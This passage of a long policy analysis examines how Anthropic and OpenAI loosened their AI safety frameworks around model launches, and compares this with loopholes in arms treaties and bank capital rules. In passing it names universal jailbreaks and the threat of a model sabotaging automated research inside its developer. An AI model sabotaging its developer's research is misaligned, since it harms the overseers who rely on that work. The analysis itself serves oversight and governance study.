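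Version 2.1 excluded an insider from the standard only if he was both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded anyone who met either condition, and it defined "sophisticated" by access instead of skill, so an ordinary engineer who could request temporary access to the right systems now counted as sophisticated. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, but they were people without that access, so the remaining promise protected the weights mainly from employees who would have had trouble reaching them. The edit clearly loosened the standard, but a reader who compared only the main list would have missed the change because "internal employees" stayed on it.

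Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not defined the systems in question or said how many people could get access, and that these people might make up a large share of its technical staff. The scope of the exclusion was still unclear in a later public exchange. A critic who had assumed that it covered 50 to 100 people estimated that a reading defended from Anthropic's side would cover 2,000 to 3,000, because it included people at the companies that run Anthropic's data centres.

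Another objection concerned outsiders. Anthropic still promised to withstand criminal gangs, which often break in by taking over an employee's account. It is hard to see how it could do so without controls on what that account could do.

Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the changelog. ASL-3 was meant to address two dangers. For biological and similar weapons, the concern was that many people would get access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the filters) than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. For automated research, the concern was sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal it.

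The critics answered that a stolen model could spread widely, and that a less careful developer could use it to speed up its own research. They added that ASL-3 had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, which was much higher. Anthropic's reasoning is fairly convincing for Opus 4, but less so for the strongest models the same standard would have covered.

The most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had already breached its policy, which required ASL-3 as soon as Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic concluded before 14 May that it could not show this for Opus 4, and its controls met only the new scope, then it was out of compliance until it changed the footnote. But it may have met the old scope with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, and it expressly allowed itself interim measures that gave the same level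 of assurance. It may also have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 after it changed the footnote.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) offers some support to each side. The company began implementing ASL-3 before any model needed it because it expected stronger ones. A team working through a standard line by line is likely to find requirements that make little sense, and equally likely to find ones it can't meet in time. The date on which Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and an assessment of its insider controls on that date would settle the matter.

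### Three days late, and three months longer

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the deadline to six months.

A one-week grace period would have covered the delay, so the delay alone doesn't explain why Anthropic doubled the interval between full tests to six months. Anthropic said the shorter cycle had pushed its teams into rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible. A second trigger also limited the risk, because a jump in capability equivalent to at least four times the training compute still required full tests before the six months were up. But a company launching a model every two months could now release about three in a row between full tests if none made such a jump.

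Outsiders know about the three days because Anthropic disclosed them, along with three other shortfalls. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic said it was now tracking such gaps. It had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy, and it clarified whether that was allowed. Finally, its tests in one area were not designed to show that a model would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale, as the policy required. Anthropic said that nobody could yet make such predictions confidently, and replaced this safety buffer with informal estimates. It dealt with two of the four shortfalls by relaxing the rule it had missed. It had a reason each time, but a reader should still record that these edits loosened the policy after a failure to comply.

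### The promise to define the next level

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The idea was that a company should know what the next danger looks like before building a model that might pose it.

Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released Opus 4. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that keeping it would "add unnecessary complexity" because thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But in the shorter summary on its website, Anthropic mentioned only the new promise.

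Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew wider attention to the change on the day of the launch. A spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the company had originally promised to define warning tests as well, and the policy did not contain them. Anthropic had also put off describing most of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". It had kept part of its original promise and removed the rest by amending the policy before the promise fell due.

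A reader who checked only the two weeks before the launch would have found the insider footnote and missed this edit.

### OpenAI and persuasion

On 15 April 2025, the same week it released GPT-4.1 and o3, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example in an election. Instead, it would rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

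This edit loosened the framework, because OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and persuasion was one of the risks it rated. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detects AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models approached them. But an outside safety researcher thought the change was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supported the change but expressed some remaining concern about manipulation and deception.

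Bogen's point suggests checking the persuasion ratings in the last system cards before the edit. If the ratings had been climbing towards High, removing the category would look like a way to avoid a block on a coming model. If they had stayed flat, it would look more like OpenAI giving up on a category that had never worked well.

The same update also loosened OpenAI's promises to have independent third parties audit its test results and to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for misuse. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had kept neither promise, and the new text on outside evaluation was "weaker but more honest". An edit like this doesn't change how the company behaves, but it removes the evidence that the company was in breach, which is one reason to keep the old versions.

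### The biological threshold of May 2026

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that could help with new biological and chemical weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern".

| | Anthropic's old wording | Anthropic's new wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help" expert-backed teams | Replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit | Loosening |
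| Scale of harm | "far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Tightening |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Mainly clarifying |

Two hypothetical models show how the old and new thresholds differ. The first halves the time an expert team needs to make something far worse than COVID-19, but the team still has to hire one of the few hundred people in the world who know how. It would have met the old threshold but doesn't meet the new one. The second replaces that specialist completely, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, so it meets only the new threshold.

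To show that Anthropic made this edit for a launch, a critic would need a real model like the first. Mythos 5 is an obvious one to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers that model and was the first of these reports after the change. The report's cut-off date was 15 July, so Anthropic had Mythos 5 by then, within 50 days of the edit. That makes the timing worth checking but doesn't show which side of the old threshold the model was on. Anthropic also had less to gain from moving this threshold than it would have a year earlier, because version 3.0 had already removed the obligation to stop when a model crossed it.

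### How often chance puts an edit before a launch

Suppose a company launches a model every 60 days and revises its framework on a day picked at random. The revision has a 23 percent chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch (14 / 60 ≈ 0.23). If the company makes five such revisions, the chance that at least one falls in that window is 74 percent (1 − (46/60)^5 ≈ 0.74). Critics naturally write about the revisions made just before a launch and not about the others.

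Anthropic revised its policy five times in the first seven months of 2026, often enough for the same problem to arise in reverse.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Ended the promise to pause | Loosening |
| 2 April | Redefined a doubling of AI progress | Mainly clarifying |
| 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Tightening |
| 26 May | Rewrote the biological and chemical threshold | Mixed |
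| 8 July | Made the automated research threshold harder to reach, and gave fewer staff the unredacted Risk Reports | Mainly loosening |

Of the 148 days from 25 February to 22 July, 70 fell within two weeks after a revision. A model launched on a random day in that period would have had a 47 percent chance of following a revision that closely. With three such launches, the chance of at least one doing so would have been 85 percent. Leaving out the two April revisions, which loosened little or nothing, reduces the 70 days to 42 and the chance for a single launch to 28 percent.

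The period matters just as much. Over a full year, the same five revisions would give 19 percent (70 / 365 ≈ 0.19). A reader should therefore choose the period and the window length before looking up the launches.

Anthropic did not amend its policy before every important release. It launched both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under the same version, which was almost nine months old by 10 February, when Opus 4.6 was already out. That day, Anthropic conceded that one threshold was becoming very hard to rule out, and two weeks later it dropped that threshold in version 3.0. A search limited to the days before a launch would miss that sequence.

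### What makes a coincidence suspicious

Timing can still be evidence that an edit was made to get a particular model released. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that 10 percent of edits are made for that reason, and that 90 percent of those edits land in the two weeks before a launch, compared with 23 percent of other edits. If an edit lands in that window, the probability that it was made to get the model released rises from 10 percent to about 30 percent.

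The fact that an edit loosened a commitment is only weak evidence that it was made for a launch, because about three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced loosened commitments, counting removals and moves to other documents. Even if every edit made for a launch loosens a commitment, the probability that this one was made for a launch rises only to about 36 percent.

A failed test is much stronger evidence. Suppose the company had just failed the requirement it then relaxed, and such failures are eight times as common with edits made for a launch as with other edits. The probability then rises to 82 percent. These figures are invented, apart from Zhu's, and the pieces of evidence aren't fully independent. But they suggest that a critic should spend less time on when the edit was made and more on finding out whether the company could have met the old requirement.

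An unexplained or unannounced change would also count against the company. Neither description fits the insider footnote very well, because Anthropic gave specific reasons, which outsiders could dispute, and posted a redline. The footnote was suspicious because it loosened a standard Anthropic was about to need, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met the old one. That justifies asking Anthropic for its records, but it doesn't prove a breach.

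### How much notice companies give

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish a new text "before any changes take effect". Anthropic gave 14 May 2025 as both the publication date and the effective date of that version, so a strict reader could question whether it had followed its own rule. The current rule removes the doubt by letting Anthropic publish "prior to or on" the effective date. Under both versions, the board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must record them in a changelog.

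OpenAI's framework also includes a change log, but the log omits rules that the company announces elsewhere, as it did for Astra. Google DeepMind lists the versions of its framework by date but published the latest version without a press release.

California's SB 53 allows more time than Anthropic's rule, giving developers 30 days after a material change to publish it, but it also requires them to justify the change. Anthropic's rule only requires a record of what changed. Neither gives outsiders a chance to object before the change takes effect. Anthropic could publish a looser requirement in the morning and release a model that depends on it the same afternoon.

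## Comparing loopholes in arms control treaties

Anthropic can change its safety policy quickly because nobody else has to agree, whereas a government that wants to change an arms control treaty has to persuade its rivals. Those rivals' lawyers have already searched the text for ways the government could cheat. Treaties still have loopholes despite this scrutiny, and diplomats have spent decades trying to close them.

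### The missile that wasn't "heavy"

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972), a product of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Article II banned converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans wanted this because they feared that large Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. But the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy". On the day of the signing, the American delegation stated that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile in service.

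The Soviet Union then replaced some of its light SS-11 missiles with the SS-19. The new missile weighed more than twice as much at launch and could carry over three times the load, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *UR-100N / SS-19 Stilleto*. Its development began in 1968 and it was first flight-tested in April 1973, according to *UR-100 (SS-19)* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Soviet engineers had therefore been working on the missile for about four years when Soviet diplomats refused to define the word that might have banned it. An AI company can be in the same position when it drafts a threshold, because it often knows roughly what its next model will be able to do.

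The United States raised the SS-19 with the Soviet Union in early 1975 but conceded that the missile broke no provision of the agreement. That November, American officials still listed the definition of "heavy" as unresolved in a paper attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975). The two sides agreed on a definition in the second SALT treaty, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which they signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified. They set the limit for light missiles at the heaviest one either side had already deployed. That was the SS-19, so the definition ruled out anything bigger but allowed the missile the United States had complained about.

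Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States in compliance talks, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at its *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that one side's interpretations are "not binding and cannot be relied upon to influence the Soviets". He recalled being told on an earlier visit to Congress that even if the SS-19 did not technically violate the agreement, it surely violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". People who had trusted Anthropic's promise to pause made a similar complaint in 2026.

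The comparison fails because treaties and safety frameworks differ in who can interpret the text. In 1972, the American definition of a "heavy" missile bound nobody because the Soviet Union rejected it. When OpenAI explained in February 2026 what it had meant by its cybersecurity safeguards, it acted on its own interpretation because nobody else had the standing to reject it.

The loophole's importance is still debatable. According to *SALT II*, the Defense Department's history of the later talks, officials around Defense Secretary James Schlesinger feared that accurate new Soviet missiles, especially the SS-18 and SS-19, could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The US Air Force thought this fear was grossly exaggerated. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) points out that American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 percent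 of the Soviet Union's "economic value". The fear nevertheless helped persuade the United States to seek new land-based missiles of its own.

### Putting a number on "significantly"

The negotiators did better with the size of silos, though only after a long argument. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Henry Kissinger arrived the day before the signing ready to accept a Soviet sentence under which silos "will not be increased". The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then proposed changing this to "will not be substantially increased" and called the change a concession to the Americans. Kissinger replied that Gromyko was withdrawing from an agreed position, and asked for a limit of 10 to 15 percent. Gromyko's colleague Leonid Smirnov objected to such precision, asking what they would do about an increase of 15½ percent.

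The American and Soviet negotiators settled on "significantly increased" and recorded a shared understanding that a silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent of its "present dimensions". This still left room for argument, because a silo that becomes 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper gains 52 percent in volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). In the 1979 SALT II treaty, the two sides limited the growth in volume to 32 percent, the increase from making a silo 15 percent wider and no deeper (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

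A company could do the same for a phrase such as "significantly more capable" by publishing a number and stating what it measures. But Graybeal warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that precision can make evasion easier. SALT I also produced the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles and banned testing other equipment "in an ABM mode". Graybeal thought that numerical limits on such testing would have invited the other side to design around them. He advised defining exactly what a treaty limits but keeping some rules about conduct general, such as the ban on deliberate concealment, so that new tricks would be easier to challenge.

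A numerical limit also has to measure something that matters. Graybeal recalled that American planners switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers in about 1966 because satellites and other remote sensors could monitor launchers more easily. But SALT I didn't limit warheads, so each side could put several warheads on one missile without using more of its allowance. California's compute threshold has a similar weakness, and it lacks the main advantage of counting launchers because satellites cannot measure how much computing went into a model.

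### A commission for awkward questions

The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance, including "situations which may be considered ambiguous". Either side could therefore ask about something odd without accusing the other of cheating. The commission met at least twice a year, and by September 1979 it was in its sixteenth session.

In 1973 and 1974, the Americans saw signs that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles, which might have been a forbidden test, and raised the matter in the commission. The Soviet side denied any such test and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars to track missiles for range safety. The activity stopped soon afterwards, without either side having to admit anything.

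The Soviet Union also complained that American crews were blocking its satellites' view of missile silos by putting shelters of about 2,700 square feet over them during construction work. The Americans insisted that the shelters were only for bad weather, but they cut the size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

In 1976, the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers that it was replacing with new ones on submarines, and admitted that it had not finished dismantling 41 of them. It agreed not to begin sea trials of any more submarines with replacement launchers until it had caught up, and it did catch up. Under this agreement, the Soviet Union's delay held up its own new submarines. A safety framework could similarly bar a company from starting its next large training run until it had finished an overdue safeguard.

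AI companies choose who settles doubts about their own frameworks. A body more like the commission would include outsiders, take questions from employees and evaluators, and record its answers before a launch.

The commission's proceedings were private, and neither side could publish them without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought that privacy had made the talks more candid. Privacy also made the talks harder for the public to judge, although the US government briefed committees of Congress and published a summary in 1978, to which the Soviets objected. Evaluators inside AI companies face the same trade-off between candor and public scrutiny. The commission could not overrule either government. Its talks worked partly because a dissatisfied government could build more weapons, whereas an AI company that ignored a similar body would face no comparable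 threat.

### Moving tanks before the count

In the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 22 states agreed to limit tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. In the two years before they signed it on 19 November 1990, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to its naval infantry, created a coastal defence force, and argued that the treaty did not cover equipment belonging to either. It made a similar claim about troop carriers in its Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran its land-based nuclear missiles.

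| Soviet equipment | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved east of the Urals before signing | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
| Held by naval infantry and coastal defence | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |
| Held by the Strategic Rocket Forces | None declared | 1,701 | None declared |
| East of the Urals, pledged for destruction or conversion by 1995 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 |

According to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, part of an official American history, the move east was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. As long as the equipment stayed there, the move may even have served the treaty's purpose of making a surprise attack in Europe harder. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised not to store the equipment in complete sets for military units, since storing it that way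 would have made a rapid return easier.

The Soviet argument that the limits did not cover naval units was much weaker. Article III applied the limits to "all" equipment of the covered types in the area, apart from a list of exceptions that did not include naval units. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading. Moving equipment east exploited a loophole at most, but transferring it to naval units looks more like a breach that the Soviet Union tried to justify legally.

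The other governments found out quickly because every signatory had to hand over detailed figures on its forces at signing. The figures also helped the Soviet Union. American officials at first suspected that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing, but the Soviets had already disclosed most of the transfers in a letter that October. By January 1991, American intelligence had reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000. The dispute over reassigned units remained, and the United States refused to proceed with ratification until the Soviet Union resolved it.

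The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains the settlement of June 1991. The Soviet Union could keep its naval equipment, up to a cap, but had to make equal cuts elsewhere and accept inspections of the naval units at other states' request. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept their troop carriers outside the treaty's limits, also under a cap. Most importantly, all other land-based equipment of the relevant types would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty or its related documents made a specific exception, so a state could no longer remove a tank from the count by moving it to another branch of its armed forces.

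Neither side had to give up its interpretation of Article III, because the drafters referred to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", a phrase they had invented to avoid deciding whether the treaty limited that equipment. They were less careful with the number of tanks. The Soviet Union had to destroy or convert half of its 933 extra tanks within the treaty area, which came to 466.5. When American lawyers pointed this out, the Soviet negotiators said it was absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

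The settlement also let the Soviet Union reclassify 753 armoured vehicles as "look-alikes", which the treaty didn't limit. It could do this by taking out the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks, so that the vehicles carried fewer troops.

The treaty and the settlement also used "shall" for legal duties and "will" for political promises. The pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals used "will". Six weeks before the deadline at the end of 1995, a Russian general announced that his country could not afford to finish in time, and the other states later accepted a new deadline of 2000. AI companies' frameworks usually contain no verb stronger than "will".

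AI companies have similarly relabelled models, calling one "experimental" or saying another is not "frontier". A framework could borrow the 1991 rule and cover every model above a certain level of ability, whatever the company calls it and whichever team uses it. It could also borrow the exchange of data by requiring the company to list its most capable models, including internal ones, with the rating of each. The comparison fails because a tank is in only one place, and moving it far from the border makes it less of a threat. A company can run copies of the same model in research and in a product at the same time, and relabelling them doesn't make either copy safer.

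### Leaving with one day's notice

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are. This escape clause does little to restrain a state that wants to leave, because that state judges whether its own reasons are good enough.

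North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors had asked to visit two sites that it wanted to keep closed. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that all but one day of its notice period had already passed in 1993. Other members disputed this and never agreed on whether North Korea had validly left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal. In 2009, the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

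Russia also went beyond the wording of an exit clause. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* describes how, in July 2007, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on conventional forces. He relied on Article XIX, which provides for withdrawal on 150 days' notice but doesn't mention suspension.

An AI company doesn't need an exit clause, because it can amend its framework. The *Interim Agreement* required six months' notice of withdrawal, but Anthropic's policy requires no advance notice of a change. A framework could require a notice period, or keep the old rules in force for any model whose training began under them, much as a state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for its earlier violations.

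Exits from treaties are at least easy to notice. North Korea's announcement that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty alarmed its neighbours and brought the matter to the Security Council. A company can remove the most important promise from its safety framework and keep the framework's name, so there may be no visible exit.

### Banning a purpose instead of a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. Even then, the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention's lists of chemicals determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, but the convention also bans the use of unlisted chemicals as weapons. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English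 city of Salisbury in 2018, its use as a weapon was already illegal, although members did not add these agents to the lists until the following year.

Many capability thresholds resemble a list of specific cases more than a definition based on purpose. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, focuses on novices and known threats. A purpose-based threshold would cover any model that makes a mass-casualty attack substantially more likely, regardless of whom it helps or how. The narrower description would still be useful for deciding which tests to run.

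But a ban based on purpose needs exceptions, and one of the convention's permitted purposes is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", for example with tear gas. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing a powerful opioid into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 people. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drug's effects. Russia could call the operation law enforcement, and governments disagreed about whether the exception covered anything stronger than tear gas. In December 2021, the convention's members decided, over Russia's opposition, that using aerosols of such drugs was inconsistent with law enforcement.

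AI rules contain similar exceptions for testing, such as the one in California's definition of deployment. These could be limited in the way the Chemical Weapons Convention limits its exception for research, which covers only "types and quantities" of chemicals consistent with that purpose. A company that gives 40,000 customers access to a model can't credibly call it a small trial, just as a laboratory can't credibly claim to need a tonne of nerve agent for research.

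Quantity is harder to define for software than for chemicals. Chemists use up a sample and inspectors can weigh what remains, but a company can test a model and then sell access to it. To limit quantity, a framework would have to cap the number of users, the number of agents running at once, or the computing power available to them.

### The missing counterparty

In 1972, Kissinger closed a loophole before anyone could use it. The United States and the Soviet Union were limiting the number of missiles on modern submarines, and the Soviets wanted to leave out their old diesel-powered boats. Kissinger asked what would happen if the Soviets put modern missiles on those. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked whether he really thought this possible, Kissinger answered that it was technically possible but probably not worth doing. The final text counted modern missiles on any submarine,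 "regardless of type".

An AI company does not have to negotiate its framework with anyone as powerful as Kissinger. Employees and outside experts may comment, but the company can ignore them. Competitors might notice a loophole but have little reason to object, since they may want to use it themselves. No one can withhold ratification, as the United States did in 1991, until the company changes the text.

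In a treaty negotiation, a rival government can refuse to sign a weaker text. For companies' AI safety frameworks, the closest substitute for that rival is a government regulating the company, because California and the European Union now have laws with penalties. But California's Attorney General did not negotiate the wording of any company's framework and can't veto an amendment.

A counterparty doesn't guarantee a good result. The Soviet Union kept the SS-19, and North Korea built nuclear weapons. A counterparty can also block attempts to fix a loophole, which is partly why the two sides took seven years to agree on what "heavy" meant. An AI company can define "significantly more capable" at any time without another party's agreement, so it is responsible if the phrase stays vague.

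## Comparing loopholes in bank regulation

Regulators set banks' safety rules, whereas AI companies write their own. A regulator can also change the rules, inspect a bank's records and order it to stop a practice. Banks have found loopholes anyway, so their history can help us judge how much a government regulator would help with AI.

Many of these loopholes concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks find capital expensive, so they look for ways to need less of it.

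### A credit line that lasts 364 days

In 1988, supervisors from twelve countries agreed on an international capital standard known as Basel I. The standard, published as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 1988), set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A loan to a company counted in full. An unused credit line counted at half its size if the bank had originally committed to it for more than a year. It didn't count if the original commitment was for a year or less, or if the bank could cancel it unconditionally at any time.

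| A $100 million credit line to a company | Share that counts | Capital at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Unused, over one year (Basel I) | 50% | $4 million |
| Unused, 364 days (Basel I) | 0% | None |
| Unused, 364 days (Basel II, standard method) | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Fully drawn, any length | 100% | $8 million |

The Committee said it was using longer maturity "broadly as a proxy for higher risk". This was reasonable, since a borrower's finances have more time to deteriorate during a longer commitment. But it meant a bank could save $4 million in capital by shortening a line from 366 days to 364.

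Plosser and Santos's *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (2018) found little sign of 364-day credit lines before the early 1990s, but many soon after Basel I. Their Liberty Street Economics article, *The Cost of Regulatory Capital* (2018), reported that fees on the unused part of short lines fell by 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points, or about 15 percent. That is $50,000 to $60,000 a year on an unused $100 million line. They found no similar change when they compared lines of one to two years with longer ones, which suggests that the capital rule was the cause. The 2024 version of their study found that banks with less capital responded most strongly.

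The Basel Committee meant to exempt short commitments, so a single 364-day credit line isn't a loophole. It becomes one when the bank and the borrower both expect to renew it every year. The borrower then has something close to long-term credit, and the bank never holds capital against the unused part.

Basel II, which the Committee completed in 2004, reduced the advantage by counting most short lines at 20 percent. In *A Little Basel Changes the Taste* (Treasury & Risk, 2005), banking experts said the 364-day line's popularity had almost certainly peaked. It did become less popular, but a charge of $1.6 million is still much less than $4 million. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, reported that lenders were increasingly offering 364-day lines with an option to extend them for up to another 364 days. The bank isn't formally committed to the extension because it can refuse, but lenders often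 want to agree to it early. If a bank did so with 64 days left, it would be committed for another 428 days, and a supervisor could reasonably ask whether the line was still short.

In March 2026, US regulators addressed the other exemption by proposing a capital charge on credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time. An expert quoted in Central Banking's *US regulators throw banks a curveball on committed credit lines* was surprised, because such lines are "essentially not legally binding commitments".

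California's threshold of 10^26 training operations is also a proxy with a single cut-off. A company planning to use 1.02 × 10^26 operations could cut the training by 3 percent and avoid the transparency report for that model. A gradual scale would reduce the benefit of such adjustments. If Basel I's charge had risen evenly from zero to $4 million over the first year, shortening a credit line from 366 days to 364 would have saved about $11,000 in capital. An AI law could similarly require a short report on smaller models and add requirements in steps for larger ones.

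### Lehman's sales at the end of each quarter

The investment bank Lehman Brothers changed how it classified its borrowing. In 2007, investors and rating agencies were worried about investment banks' leverage, the ratio of their assets to their shareholders' money. Lehman needed to report lower leverage, but many of its property assets were hard to sell without a large loss.

Investment banks often borrow for a few days through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they hand over securities for cash and agree to buy them back. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the borrower's balance sheet. Under an American accounting standard, SFAS 140, a firm could record a repo as a sale only if it had given up control of the securities, which depended partly on whether it had received enough cash to buy replacements. SFAS 140 said that a firm receiving as much as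 98 percent of the securities' value would typically still have control, and that other arrangements typically fell "well outside that guideline".

In transactions it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 in cash, or about 95 percent of their value. It argued that $100 could not buy replacements for $105 of securities, so it had given up control of them and made a sale. But it still received the income from the securities and had to buy them back.

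Valukas (2010) investigated the practice for the bankruptcy court after Lehman collapsed. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, he found that Lehman usually moved the securities for seven to ten days around the end of a quarter and used the cash to pay other debts. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed money to buy the securities back.

| End of quarter | Securities moved | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
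|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter, 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| First quarter, 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Second quarter, 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

The last row is easy to reproduce with round numbers. A firm with $28 billion in equity and $389 billion in net assets has net leverage of 13.9 (389 / 28). If it records $50 billion of its securities as sold and pays off debts with the cash, the ratio falls to 12.1 (339 / 28). That is a change of 1.8, 18 times the 0.1 that Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, treated as material in its working papers.

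Lehman couldn't find an American law firm to confirm that these were true sales under US law. To support its American accounts, it relied on a narrow opinion that the London firm Linklaters had written under English law for Lehman's European business. Lehman's American units sent their securities to London for the transactions. According to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, nobody suggested that Linklaters had violated UK law.

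Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with the accounting standard. He concluded that Lehman could have misled investors either way, because it hid the practice and stated in its accounts that it treated repos as loans. He also had strong evidence of its purpose. Lehman used Repo 105 even though it cost more than an ordinary repo and Lehman could have done ordinary repos with the same securities and largely the same lenders. In April 2008, Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, called it "another drug we r on".

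AI companies have used convenient labels too, but Lehman's timing suggests a different loophole, in reports that describe a company's models on a single day. A company could restrict a risky internal model to a few researchers shortly before the cut-off date and restore everyone's access soon after. Anthropic would have to disclose some of these changes because it must report temporary departures from its earlier practices, but a company whose framework lacks that duty could leave them out.

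Reporting an average or a maximum for the period, instead of the figure on the last day, would help. If a firm the size of Lehman moved $50 billion off its balance sheet for ten days of a 91-day quarter, including the last, its leverage would fall by 1.8 on the last day, but its average leverage for the quarter would fall by only about 0.2. An AI company could report the largest number of people and agents using each model during the period.

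The Linklaters opinion suggests a check on outside reviews. A company could ask several evaluators to endorse its safeguards and publish only the favourable answers, or ask a question too narrow to produce an unfavourable one. To prevent this, a framework could require the company to disclose every evaluator it approached and the exact question it asked each one.

### The model that ended JPMorgan's breach

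The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how JPMorgan changed a measurement that was supposed to limit its risk. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion in excess deposits, and some of its London staff traded credit derivatives, which pay out according to whether borrowers default. The bank limited their risk partly through value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. JPMorgan used a 95 percent confidence level, so losses should have exceeded the estimate on about five of every 100 trading days.

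The investment office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. On 16 January 2012, the London trades pushed both over their limits, and the bank stayed over for four days. On 23 January, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. Staff expected a new VaR model by the end of the month.

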